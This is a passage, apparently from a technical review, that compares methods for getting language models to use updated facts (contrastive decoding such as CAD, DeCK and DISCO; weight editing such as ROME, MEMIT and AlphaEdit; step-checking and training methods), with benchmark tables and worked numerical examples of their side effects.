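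CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which sets α to H_ctx / (H_mem + H_ctx), equivalent to τ = H_mem / H_ctx. Since the method acts only when H_ctx is larger, the automatic mode can only move the answer towards memory. If we count only the two answers in the failed edit about France, τ would be about 0.01 and "French" would score far higher than the other answer. On ordinary retrieved passages, the mode raised Llama 3's scores slightly on five of six tasks, including from 43.1 to 46.7 percent on HotpotQA, and lowered its score by 0.3 points on the sixth.

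An operator who sets the weight by hand may know where a passage came from, which an entropy formula cannot take into account. A system could then favour the context for its own edits and favour memory for pages from an open search. A single setting cannot do this when both kinds of text are in the same prompt.

### Strengthening memory can undo edits

Some decoding methods try to make models more truthful by bringing out what they have memorised. DoLa, for instance, contrasts the predictions of a network's later layers with those of its earlier ones. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such methods make models harder to edit.

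Bi and colleagues compared DoLa with three other methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. ICD subtracts the predictions of a model trained to produce falsehoods, while ITI and TruthX change activity inside the network. They measured factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. To test edits, they used a corrected version of MQuAKE, with only the relevant edits and ten worked examples in the prompt. They also ran a separate test with MeLLo.

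| Method | TruthfulQA, multiple-choice score | Edited questions, ten examples | Edited questions, MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 54.6 | 81.3 | 54.5 |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
| ICD | 69.1 | 64.9 | 29.8 |
| ITI | 54.7 | 67.5 | 31.5 |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 32.7 | 22.6 |

Every method lowered accuracy on edited questions. DoLa gained 6.2 points on TruthfulQA but lost about 15 on each edit test. TruthX had the largest gain in factual accuracy and the largest loss on edits. On the 13-billion-parameter model, DoLa reduced accuracy from 86.1 to 70.2 percent with ten examples, and from 63.8 to 35.6 percent with MeLLo. The largest decline is 69.7 percent in the abstract but 67.9 percent in the main results. The 67.9 percent figure is the relative drop in TruthX's score, from 82.5 to 26.5, when the model wrote out its reasoning.

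Memorised facts may not be the only cause. ITI hardly changed the TruthfulQA score but lowered the score on edited questions by 13.8 points, which suggests that it also disrupted the model in other ways. In the paper's preprint, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe some failures in which the model ignored the format of the worked examples. They also provide more direct evidence of a shift towards memory. On 2,000 questions involving stubborn knowledge, every method made tokens from the new fact less probable on average and tokens from the old fact more probable.

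An operator who turns on a method like DoLa to reduce false statements may therefore also weaken corrections in the prompt. The same effect would offer some protection against planted falsehoods, but the method cannot distinguish them from genuine updates.

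## Does the adjustment damage reasoning and text that the new fact does not concern?

Contrastive decoding changes the scores at every step of a reply, even though most steps don't involve the new fact. Shi and colleagues note in a footnote that CAD has no effect when the context is irrelevant to the next word. Real prompts almost never meet this condition, because it must hold for every token the model might plausibly write, not only the old and new answers.

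Adding a passage to the prompt affects more than the facts in the answer. Because the passage is written in full sentences, it makes a full-sentence answer more likely. It also makes its own names and numbers more likely throughout the reply. The prompts for the two passes may also carry different instructions. Jiang and colleagues tell the model to rely on the references in the context pass but just to answer the question in the memory pass. These differences all shift the odds of words like "because" and of the special token that ends an answer. CAD cannot separate these shifts from the ones that carry the new fact, so it amplifies them all.

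Suppose a model is choosing between "because" and "but", and "because" leads by 0.6 logits in the memory pass and 0.2 in the context pass (invented numbers). Ordinary decoding with the context picks "because". CAD at α = 1 adds the change between the passes, −0.4, to the context lead of 0.2, which puts "but" ahead by 0.2 and may reverse the argument. DeCK's milder subtraction would leave "because" ahead by 0.08. This choice does not involve a fact, and a small difference in style between the two prompts would be enough to cause the error.

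Wang and colleagues measured how much CAD reorders the 20 most probable tokens at each step by correlating their rankings before and after the adjustment, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. The correlation was 0.56 on passages that contradicted the model's memory and 0.57 on passages that agreed with it, so CAD disturbed the ranking about as much when there was nothing to correct. For AdaCAD, which varies the strength of the adjustment with the distance between the two passes, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.94 respectively. These figures overstate the effect on the text itself, because most of the 20 tokens have no real chance of being chosen.

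In one example, a model was asked how many steps the CN Tower has and given a passage that also mentioned people who had climbed it. Ordinary decoding gave 1,776 steps, the figure for the main deck. With CAD, the model answered that Brendan Keenoy had climbed the stairs in 7 minutes and 52 seconds. A model would hardly produce that name without the passage, so the ratio between the name's probability with the passage and without it strongly favoured the name, even though it had nothing to do with the question.

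### Answers that run on or stop short

The decision to end an answer is especially exposed, because it comes up after every word. Let L be the logit of the best continuing word minus the logit of the end token. Jiang and colleagues apply the general formula to this pair:

L(τ) = L_ctx + (τ − 1) × (L_ctx − L_mem)

If the passage makes continuing more likely than it was from memory alone, the bracket is positive, and any τ above 1 pushes the model further towards continuing. If the passage makes stopping more likely, the same formula cuts answers short. The push grows in proportion to τ − 1 and has no upper limit.

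Suppose the model has written the complete answer "Sudan", and the end token leads the next word by 1.5 in the memory pass and by 0.5 in the context pass. Ordinary decoding stops there with or without the context. At τ = 2, CAD's usual setting for conflicts, the next word's adjusted lead over the end token, L, is −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, so the model keeps writing. Now suppose the model has written "Greenland", and "shark" leads the end token by 2.5 in the memory pass and by 1.0 in the context pass. At the same setting, L is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer ends one word early.

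Jiang and colleagues found both errors, and a third kind, in models that had a true passage in front of them:

- Llama 3 8B ran on. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids from the passage.
- Qwen2.5 7B stopped early. "Greenland shark" became "Greenland", "Alexander Fleming" became "Alexander" and "Sargasso Sea" became "Sargasso".
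- Mistral 7B produced filler, such as rows of underscores, the bare word "Instructions:" and a copyright notice from a homework website.

The filler appears because CAD divides by probabilities that can be very small. Suppose the right word has a probability close to 1 both with and without the passage, while an underscore has a probability of 1 in 10,000 with it and 1 in a billion without it. At α = 1, CAD squares each word's probability with the passage and divides by its probability without it, which makes the underscore ten times as probable as the right word. A plausibility filter like DeCK's would discard the underscore before the subtraction. It would do much less to correct length, since continuing and stopping are often both plausible.

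Jiang and colleagues' explanation of Qwen's errors does not fit their own formula. They write that Qwen's memory pass gives stopping a high probability and that the negative exponent amplifies it. But the higher a token's probability in the memory pass, the more a negative exponent lowers its score, so Qwen would stop early only if the passage had raised the odds of stopping. They also illustrate the three errors with selected answers and do not count how often each occurs.

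In the agreement cases in TriState-Bench, the model already knows the fact and the passage confirms it, so there is nothing to correct. The table gives exact-match percentages for these cases at increasing adjustment strengths and shows how quickly the damage appears.

| τ | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (memory alone) | 91.0 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 94.3 |
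| 0.5 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 93.8 |
| 0.75 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 64.8 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 93.8 |
| 1.25 | 41.5 | 83.8 | 73.5 | 92.0 |
| 1.5 | 30.5 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 85.5 |
| 2 (CAD) | 21.3 | 25.0 | 36.3 | 72.5 |

Llama 3's results fit the derivation best. Adding a true passage to the prompt lowered its score from 91.0 to 64.8 percent before any adjustment, presumably because the passage already made its answers longer. CAD then extended the same shift. A τ of 1.25, which is as strong as DeCK's subtraction in its main experiments, lowered Llama 3's score by another 23 points and Qwen's by 12.5, but hardly affected the other two models. A strength that is safe for one model can therefore harm another of about the same size.

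### Losses on ordinary questions

The same study also used Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TabMWP, four standard tests whose passages or tables can be trusted. HotpotQA requires the model to combine facts from several articles, and TabMWP asks for calculations from small tables, such as the average size of eight coin collections. The table gives exact-match percentages for ordinary decoding, CAD at α = 1 and AdaCAD, in that order.

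| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.6 / 14.8 / 28.3 | 54.4 / 18.6 / 51.3 | 18.6 / 5.4 / 16.8 | 29.5 / 12.6 / 29.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 / 15.8 / 36.9 | 56.5 / 23.9 / 54.9 | 19.5 / 4.6 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 5.7 / 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 / 21.9 / 57.2 | 39.2 / 7.0 / 33.5 | 29.0 / 3.7 / 24.1 | 37.5 / 13.6 / 37.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5 / 30.4 / 47.8 | 59.0 / 38.1 / 58.5 | 23.8 / 10.6 / 23.6 | 21.1 / 14.8 / 21.7 |

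CAD lowered all sixteen scores, in most cases by more than half. AdaCAD's scores were usually within a few points of those from ordinary decoding, and sometimes higher. But on the agreement cases, Llama 3 8B lost about 16 points with AdaCAD, while the other three models lost at most 4.

Wang and colleagues had already found similar losses with their own prompts. On TabMWP, CAD at α = 1 lowered four models' scores by 18 to 26 points. Llama 3 70B fell from 66.7 to 48.6 percent, so size evidently offers little protection. Tuning α to 0.5 reduced the loss but did not remove it. Llama 3 8B then scored 46.9 percent on these calculations, compared with 52.2 percent without CAD.

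Training a model to follow instructions doesn't remove the problem either. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, CAD lowered the score on agreement cases from 89.8 to 53.3 percent for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 73.0 to 25.2 percent for the chat version of Llama 2 13B. AdaCAD lowered each model's score by less than 2 points.

### Wordy answers and wrong answers

An exact-match score counts a correct but long answer, such as "Sudan has the most pyramids of any country in the world", as a failure. For example, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 answers in full sentences whatever the decoding method, and it scored only 2.5 percent on agreement cases under ordinary decoding. Part of the damage in the tables may therefore be harmless, because a reader would still get the right answer.

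Jiang and colleagues also report F1, which gives credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model wrote). "Greenland" scores 67 percent against "Greenland shark", because its precision is 1 and its recall is one half. A 16-word sentence that contains the correct answer, "Sudan", scores 12 percent.

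The gap between exact match and F1 gives a rough idea of what the failed answers contained. An exact answer has an F1 of 100 percent, so the average F1 of the remaining answers can be calculated from the two scores. The table gives this average for agreement cases.

| Model | Ordinary: exact match / F1 | CAD: exact match / F1 | Average F1 of CAD's inexact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 / 73.9 | 21.3 / 37.9 | 21% |
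| Mistral 7B | 82.8 / 87.8 | 25.0 / 27.5 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.0 / 90.8 | 36.3 / 56.2 | 31% |
| Llama 2 13B | 93.8 / 95.8 | 72.5 / 80.4 | 29% |

Mistral's losses are real. The study limited replies to 32 tokens, and even a reply that long would usually score more than 3 percent if it contained the right name, so most of Mistral's inexact answers must have lacked it. Llama 3's figure of 21 percent could result from nearly all its inexact answers being right but wordy, or from a mixture of slightly long answers and wrong ones.

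Qwen's F1 score is too high, since "Greenland" gets two thirds of the credit although it names an island, not a fish. Simply checking whether each reply contains the full correct name would separate these cases much better than either measure does.

### Why did CAD help in 2023?

In the original 2023 experiments, CAD at the same strength improved results on Natural Questions for every model except FLAN-T5. Wang et al. and Jiang et al. later found losses for every base model they tested. Among the instruction-tuned models that Jiang et al. tested, only Qwen2.5 gained, from 0.9 to 4.6 percent. No model appears in both the original and later studies, so nobody has isolated the cause of the difference.

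The most likely explanation is that the older models made poor use of passages, as LLaMA's low starting score suggests, so CAD could improve them a lot. FLAN-T5 already scored above 80 percent, and a model that uses the passage well has less to gain from CAD, regardless of how it was trained.

However, a low starting score cannot be the whole explanation. The smaller GPT-Neo started from 31.9 percent in 2023 and gained 8 points, while Llama 3 8B started from almost the same score in 2026 and lost 17.

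Answer length may account for some of the difference, because CAD can shorten answers as well as lengthen them. If the older models tended to ramble and the passage made them somewhat more likely to stop, CAD would have raised their exact-match scores without making the answers more accurate. Shi and colleagues reported only exact match on these questions, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

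Prompts and scoring rules also affect the results. Wang and colleagues measured 44.6 percent for Llama 3 8B with ordinary decoding on Natural Questions, 13 points more than Jiang and colleagues did for the same model. CAD also lost less in the earlier of the two studies, 8.7 points. The size of the damage is therefore uncertain, but two separate groups found damage in newer models, and results for those models are the better guide for choosing a method today.

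### Plans that depend on memorised facts

The tests so far used short answers, which contain few words that the adjustment could disturb. Writing out reasoning also involves choosing which facts to look up and in what order. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* examines whether an edit can disrupt those choices.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 300 multi-hop questions from MQuAKE before and after editing the relevant facts. They tested three methods that supply edits through the prompt (MeLLo, PokeMQA and EditCoT) and one that changes the weights (MEMIT). For MeLLo and PokeMQA, the "before" condition used the same procedure but stored the original fact instead of the edited one. This is a useful control because the model received retrieved text in both conditions and only the content of the fact changed.

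An edit changes the names in a chain of reasoning but should leave its structure alone. To find the occupation of the spouse of a play's author, a model needs the author, then the spouse, then the occupation, whoever these people are. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini list the relation used at each step, then compared the lists from before and after the edit:

similarity = (sum of the similarities between steps in the same position) / (number of steps in the longer list)

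None of the four methods scored above 0.65, on a scale where two identical plans would score 1. Accuracy fell sharply after editing, and methods whose plans changed less tended to be more accurate. In some replies, the model stopped following the question and instead generated text to reconcile the edit with what it had memorised.

The similarity score may overstate the damage. A three-step plan that loses only its last step scores 0.67. One extra step near the beginning moves every later step out of position, although the reasoning might still be sound. Even two plans that the same model wrote for the same question at different times might not score 1. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence, although it also includes cases where the model planned correctly but gave the old fact.

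The paper's remedy, DecKER, has the model write the plan before receiving any edit. The model puts a numbered placeholder wherever a name would go and labels it with a type, such as person or country. For the question about the author of *Three Sisters*, the plan would be roughly "the author is person 1, the spouse of person 1 is person 2, and the occupation of person 2 is the answer."

DecKER then fills the placeholders one at a time. For each step, it searches the store of edits and tests whether the best match scores above a threshold and whether it beats the second-best match by a clear margin. If the two tests disagree, the model judges whether the edit's original version would have filled the placeholder. When an edit applies, the program copies the new name into the plan, including every later step that uses it. In the paper's example, the edit makes the spouse Frederick IV. When no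 edit applies, the model fills the placeholder from memory.

Because a first plan may be faulty, DecKER generates several. It keeps the half with the lowest model uncertainty and, from those, picks the plan whose filled-in names best match their expected types. Accuracy fell only slightly after editing. The plans were identical before and after editing because, by design, both conditions share one plan.

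These experiments edit facts in the prompt or in the weights, and none adjusts the output scores, so they are only indirect evidence about contrastive decoding. DeCK and ATBias use the same kind of prompt and therefore inherit any disruption it causes. They might reduce that disruption where the model would otherwise contradict the edit, as in DeCK's example, where ordinary decoding still produced Vince McMahon. Or they might add to it by changing words that connect the steps of a plan.

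### A claim without control questions

Bi and colleagues write that ATBias does not interfere with a model's reasoning, because it adjusts only tokens that match the names in a fact. The argument is reasonable, since a connective that matches no name keeps its score, and when no token matches, only the filter can change the output. But a token such as "in" can falsely match a name such as "Dawkins" and be adjusted anyway, and the paper does not directly test the claim.

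Its test sets contain only questions that an edit affects, with no control set of questions whose answers the edit should not change. The same is true of the 2024 preprint by Bi and colleagues that introduced DeCK.

The high scores on multi-hop questions rule out wholesale damage, since a model could hardly reach them if the adjustment regularly disrupted its reasoning. However, a gain on edited facts can hide a loss elsewhere. If, out of 100 questions, a method corrects 15 answers that relied on memorised facts but causes reasoning errors in 5 others, the score still rises by 10 points. An editing benchmark also does not test questions unrelated to the edit in the prompt, which could be most of the questions in a long conversation.

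The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' tests, in which CAD did worse than ordinary decoding when the passages lacked the answer. That result may not apply to DeCK with one-line edits, because the tests used long retrieved passages and CAD is stronger than DeCK.

A direct test would be cheap. It needs questions whose answers the edit does not change, of several kinds. If the edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, some questions should involve the same people (who wrote *The Shining*?), some the same relation with other people (who wrote *Emma*?), and some should have no connection, such as arithmetic problems with written-out working. The model would answer each question three times:

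1. with no edit in the prompt and ordinary decoding
2. with the edit in the prompt and ordinary decoding
3. with the edit in the prompt and the adjusted scores

The difference between the first two runs measures the damage done by the prompt, which DecKER's experiments suggest could be considerable, and the difference between the last two measures the damage done by the adjustment. Experimenters should count answers that changed from right to wrong separately from those that changed from wrong to right, because the two can cancel out. They should also record the length of each reply and check whether it contains the correct answer, so that they don't mistake a wordy reply for a wrong one.

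Detecting small effects requires a fairly large test. If the adjustment spoiled 4 percent of answers and repaired 2 percent, about 1,200 questions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the net loss at the usual 5 percent significance level. MQuAKE-Hard, with 429 questions, would be too small to detect it reliably.

### Longer texts

CAD does better on longer texts than its losses on short answers would suggest. When Shi and colleagues had eight models summarise news articles at α = 0.5, CAD improved every model on every measure. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, a factual-consistency score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on the CNN-DM news stories and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries. In one case, ordinary decoding gave a dead actor an age and a first name that were not in the article, while CAD kept to the roles the article mentioned.

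These gains may partly reflect the baseline, because Shi and colleagues drew words at random from the most likely candidates. Wang and colleagues found that greedy decoding produced better summaries than sampling on CNN-DM, so they used it for every method. With greedy decoding, Llama 3 70B and the same α, CAD barely changed the factual consistency score on news, from 91.4 to 91.0 on CNN-DM and from 85.3 to 84.3 on XSum. But on meeting transcripts, CAD raised the score from 76.7 to 83.9, and AdaCAD raised it to 85.1.

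When asked to summarise what a city council had said about its 2016 budget, the model under CAD instead continued the transcript, adding a new speaker who introduced himself to the mayor. The memory pass had received the instruction to summarise but not the transcript, so it would have given high probability to the typical wording of a summary, which the subtraction then penalised. A speaker's label is likely only with the transcript, so the subtraction would have penalised it less. The adjustment is meant to keep the model close to its source, but it can also make the model copy the source's format.

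*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) used CAD as a baseline for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three tasks. In ASQA, the model answers ambiguous questions using five Wikipedia passages broken down into short statements. QAMParI asks for lists, such as the books that a particular artist illustrated, and the birthplace task asks for people of a given occupation born in a given place. In these two tasks, a larger model drafts and checks a list of statements, and Llama turns them into a final answer. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

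| Task and measure | Ordinary decoding | CAD |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, share of correct answers mentioned | 52.5 ± 2.1 | 56.2 ± 2.1 |
| QAMParI, precision | 11.6 ± 1.2 | 15.7 ± 1.7 |
| QAMParI, recall (at most five answers) | 21.4 ± 2.0 | 23.8 ± 2.4 |
| QAMParI, F1 | 13.5 ± 1.3 | 17.5 ± 1.8 |
| Birthplaces, share of claims that are true | 65.9 ± 4.5 | 63.6 ± 5.4 |

CAD's advantage is clearest on QAMParI, where both precision and F1 improved by more than the uncertainty in the scores. The slight fall on birthplaces could easily be due to chance. Unlike exact match, ASQA's measure does not penalise extra text, because it checks only whether the correct short answers appear somewhere in the reply. This probably explains part of the contrast with the short-answer results. For the same reason, the gain on ASQA is weak evidence about whether CAD added false statements or made the text less coherent.

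He and colleagues also built a task that comes much closer to testing whether a model can override firmly memorised facts throughout a longer text. They gave each model a list of statements for a short biography but attached them to the wrong famous person, so that Oscar Wilde, for example, became a discoverer of quantum mechanics. On a scale that rewards including every statement and adding no others, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 83.5 with the true biographies and 23.7 with the false ones. Claude 3.5 fell from 93.1 to 1.0, mostly because it declined to write the false ones. The published results for this task do not include CAD, so they do not show whether the method can keep several paragraphs consistent with a false premise without making the prose worse.

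### Models that reason at length

Three of the models in that comparison write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they had the same difficulty. QwQ 32B fell from 87.6 to 64.1, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 from 87.5 to 58.8, and Qwen 3 32B from 88.2 to 48.2. Long reasoning therefore does not by itself make a model use a new fact. All three models used ordinary decoding, so these scores do not show how contrastive decoding would affect such models.

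An adjustment could be much riskier in longer outputs. Suppose it introduces a harmful word at one step in a thousand. A ten-token answer would then contain such a word about 1 percent of the time, and a 2,000-token reasoning chain about 86 percent. Some models correct their own mistakes, so not every harmful word would lead to a wrong answer.

Damage per token may also fall once the reasoning has stated the new fact. Both passes can then read it, so their scores should agree more closely and leave less difference for the subtraction to amplify. Finding out how far this offsets the greater number of steps would require experiments on reasoning models, since it can't be inferred from results for short answers.

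## When is another way of updating a model's facts better?

A decoding adjustment leaves the old fact in the model's weights, so it must override that fact again in every reply. The alternatives are to change the weights, check each step of the reasoning, train the model to use new facts, or alter activity inside the network. These methods differ in how reliably the model uses the new fact, how well it applies the fact's consequences, what else they disturb, and the resources they need.

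### Writing the fact into the weights

MEMIT and AlphaEdit, like ROME, change the weights of the layers that seem to store a fact. The prompt then doesn't have to state the new fact, and the model runs at its usual speed.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, applied edits from ZSRE to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one after another. The model wrote its answers unaided, whereas many earlier tests inflated scores by giving the model the start of the correct answer. The comparison method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), keeps the edits as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first to the edited questions and then to questions about the edit's consequences.

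| Edits so far | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 / 11 | 74 / 13 | 83 / 9 | 97 / 48 |
| 500 | 2 / 1 | 71 / 14 | 80 / 14 | 91 / 48 |
| 1,000 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 74 / 13 | 85 / 46 |
| Whole dataset | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 69 / 9 | 84 / 46 |

ROME's score had already fallen to 2 percent after 50 edits. AlphaEdit's declined much less as edits accumulated, but it answered only 10 percent of the consequence questions even after a single edit, so accumulated edits cannot be the main reason for that weakness. With 1,000 edits, giving the AlphaEdit model SCR's retrieved text produced about the same score on edited questions as SCR alone, but a much lower score on consequence questions (29.5 percent instead of 46.3).

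Weight editing seems to work well even on facts the model was sure of. After a single edit, MEMIT succeeded on 85 percent of the facts the model had been confident about and 66 percent of the others. ROME and AlphaEdit also did better on the first group. Editing the weights may therefore change a memorised fact when a correction in the prompt does not.

The side effects can be severe. He, Song and colleagues (2025) tested an edited reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics problems in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same study. The model's average score was 53.5 percent before editing. ROME reduced it to 50.7 percent after 10 edits and to zero after 100, while AlphaEdit left it at 53.1 percent after 100.

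Damage to unrelated facts is harder to judge. Both papers define their main measure of it as the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. An unedited model should score 100 percent, but unedited Llama 3.1 scored 14.3, so the measure must in practice count correct answers. Ren and colleagues also compared answers token by token, and on that check the unedited model does score 100 percent. After all the edits, AlphaEdit left 1.3 percent of unrelated answers unchanged and SCR left 46.0 percent. SCR's retrieved text therefore changed more than half of the answers, although some changes may have affected only the wording.

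Ren and colleagues explain the damage geometrically. The hidden states, the vectors of numbers that pass between layers, vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts a state by c in a direction whose usual variation is s, the relative change is

R = |c| / s

The same shift can be negligible in one direction and very large in another. This is plausible, but it does not explain why some methods last longer than others. In two other models, single edits by AlphaEdit and MEMIT produced almost identical values of R in most of the layers measured. A direction that hardly varies may also carry little information the model uses.

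AlphaEdit took 14 seconds to apply an edit and 0.83 seconds to answer a question. SCR stored an edit almost instantly but took 1.75 seconds per question with 1,000 edits in the store, a slowdown similar to that of DeCK's two passes. Applying 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit would take nearly four hours, and its faster answers would make up for that time only after about 15,000 questions.

### When the old fact comes back

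A model whose weights have been edited can return to its old answer when that answer appears in the prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3 8B Instruct and then placed misleading text before each question. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as US president went back to naming Joe Biden when the prompt began with a question about whether Biden was the president.

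When the added text was an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, the model returned to that answer in 72.5 percent of cases after AlphaEdit and 55.0 percent after ROME. When the added text was a question mentioning the old answer, AlphaEdit's rate was 34.5 percent. Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which such text had already undone an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method, so these are not general failure rates. The results do show that an edited model can score almost perfectly on the plain question and still return to the old answer when text is added. The study did not test supplying the new facts in the prompt, where text that supports the old answer can also cause failures.

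Long reasoning can undo a weight edit even without any misleading text. Ren and colleagues edited the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model to place the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax. In its reasoning, the model mistook Hornax for the star's name and concluded that the constellation was Hercules, the original answer.

Another edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model first named Dagobert but then switched to Clovis I, another Frankish king, as its final answer. Ren and colleagues class this as a return to outdated knowledge, but the father in the myth is Oedipus, so the edit seems to have produced a new error instead. After single edits, this model answered 43 percent of the edited questions correctly with AlphaEdit, compared with 85 percent with SCR.

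### Correcting an edited model as it writes

Decoding can also correct a model after a weight edit. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge*, propose a method for this called DISCO. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to London, the edited model may still say that the tower is in France. DISCO compares each token's probability in the edited model with its probability in the original:

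Δ(y) = p_edit(y) − p_orig(y)

score(y) = p_edit(y) + α × Δ(y)

The main experiments used α = 1. Before the addition, DISCO sets any positive Δ to zero for tokens in the original model's answer and in the new fact's object, here "London". It avoids boosting "London" because that is the wrong answer to a question about a country. DeCK and ATBias instead favour the words of the new fact. The probabilities below are invented.

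| Next token | Original model | Edited model | Δ after the limits | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| England | 0.05 | 0.35 | +0.30 | 0.65 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 (from +0.15) | 0.20 |

DISCO uses differences between probabilities, whereas CAD uses differences between logits, so DISCO is weak when the old answer still has most of the probability. In the failed edit about London, where "Europe" kept about 99 percent of the probability, DISCO would need an α of about 100 to put "Australia" ahead, while CAD needs about 0.5.

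Sun and colleagues present DISCO as a correction for edited models in general, but the version they tested edits facts through the prompt and changes no weights. Its "original model" is therefore the memory pass, the same model run without the edit in the prompt. On ZSRE questions one step removed from the edit, using DISCO instead of IKE raised Llama 2 7B's exact-match score from 10.9 to 33.5 percent and its F1 from 50.9 to 63.9.

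It is unclear how much of this gain came from the contrast. With α cut to 0.1, exact match was still 31.9 percent and F1 63.7. Such a small α can reverse only fairly close choices, so either many answers were nearly tied or other differences from IKE, such as the choice of worked examples, account for much of the gain. The paper does not report a run with α = 0, which would have settled the question. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 also lowered the F1 between the model's answers to unrelated questions and its original answers, from 70.1 to 62.7.

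With a real weight edit, a system would have to keep both the original and edited models in memory and run both for every token. This might help prevent the model from reverting to the old fact. A mention of Biden in the prompt should make "Biden" more likely in both models, and the subtraction would remove part of that increase. Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Checking each reasoning step

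DeepEdit, by Wang and colleagues, controls whole sentences instead of tokens. The model writes the next step of its reasoning, and a search finds the stored edits closest to that step. The same model, given a few examples of good and bad steps, then checks whether its own step and each retrieved edit are valid. A valid step must not repeat an earlier one or contradict an edit, and it must connect to the step before it and be relevant to the question.

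DeepEdit continues from the closest valid edit, or from the model's own sentence if no edit qualifies. If a line of reasoning fails, it can go back to another candidate, and it stops at the first answer. In the example where MeLLo missed the edit placing Bucharest in North America, DeepEdit retrieved that edit and correctly named the continent where George Orwell died.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the store held all of a test set's edits, first with MeLLo and then with DeepEdit.

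| Model | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 25.1 → 53.7 | 1.6 → 48.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 11.8 → 12.9 | 1.6 → 7.0 |

The method depends on how well the model judges its own steps. When judging whether two steps were connected, GPT-3.5 was right 91.5 percent of the time and Llama 2 was right 77.9 percent. If the errors were independent, GPT-3.5 would get four judgments in a row right 70 percent of the time, and Llama 2 would do so 37 percent of the time.

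Wang and colleagues also ran a control test that the DeCK and ATBias papers lack. They gave GPT-3.5 questions from MQuAKE-3K with a store that held only edits from other cases. Its accuracy was 55.7 percent without any editing method, 55.5 percent with DeepEdit and 54.2 percent with MeLLo. The control is imperfect because the same paper found that edits from other cases can change an answer. It is still direct evidence that checking steps need not greatly reduce accuracy on questions the edits don't concern.

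### Training a model to use edits

Training can teach a model to use whatever edit it receives, instead of teaching it a particular new fact. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CoT2Edit. Another language model writes examples of reasoning from an edit to the right answer, and the model in training first imitates them. Reinforcement learning then compares several of the model's answers to the same question and reinforces those that are correct and follow the required format.

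After training, the system retrieves the closest edit for each question and adds it to the prompt, so new facts require no further training. The initial training took at most four hours, and answering took slightly longer than with IKE (1.93 seconds against 1.71).

On MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, Llama 3 8B scored 92.0 percent with CoT2Edit, 78.7 with the next best method and 65.4 with IKE. Fu and colleagues call their test sets unseen, but some training examples came from the first 2,000 MQuAKE cases, so this result may overstate how well the skill transfers. ConvSent, which edits the opinions a model expresses, is a better test of transfer. CoT2Edit scored 87.3 percent on it with 1,000 edits and 85.2 with 10,000, while AlphaEdit fell from 76.1 to 53.1.

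Most of the improvement came from imitation. On CounterFact, the success rate on edited facts was 55.1 percent without training, 91.0 after imitation alone and 93.6 after both stages. As a side effect of the training, the model scored 73.1 percent on unrelated ZSRE questions, while IKE scored 100.

Training a model to follow supplied facts probably helps the newest commercial models less, since several of them already follow a clear statement in the prompt almost every time. It also doesn't help a model detect when those facts are false.

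### Changing a layer or an attention head

Another approach acts inside the network, before the model computes its final scores. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, found that the answer stated in the context is sometimes easier to read from a middle layer than from the last one. Their method, CaLE, multiplies the hidden state h at one such layer by a constant:

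h′ = α × h, with α = 5 on CounterFact

In Llama models, each later layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so the update it produces is roughly the usual size. The layer adds that update to a state that is now five times as large, so it has much less influence on the final scores. This helps if the later layers would have restored the memorised answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CounterFact for Llama 2 7B.

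| Method | Context agrees with memory | Context does not match memory | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 90.9 | 42.5 | 54.3 |
| CAD | 79.5 | 57.9 | 63.7 |
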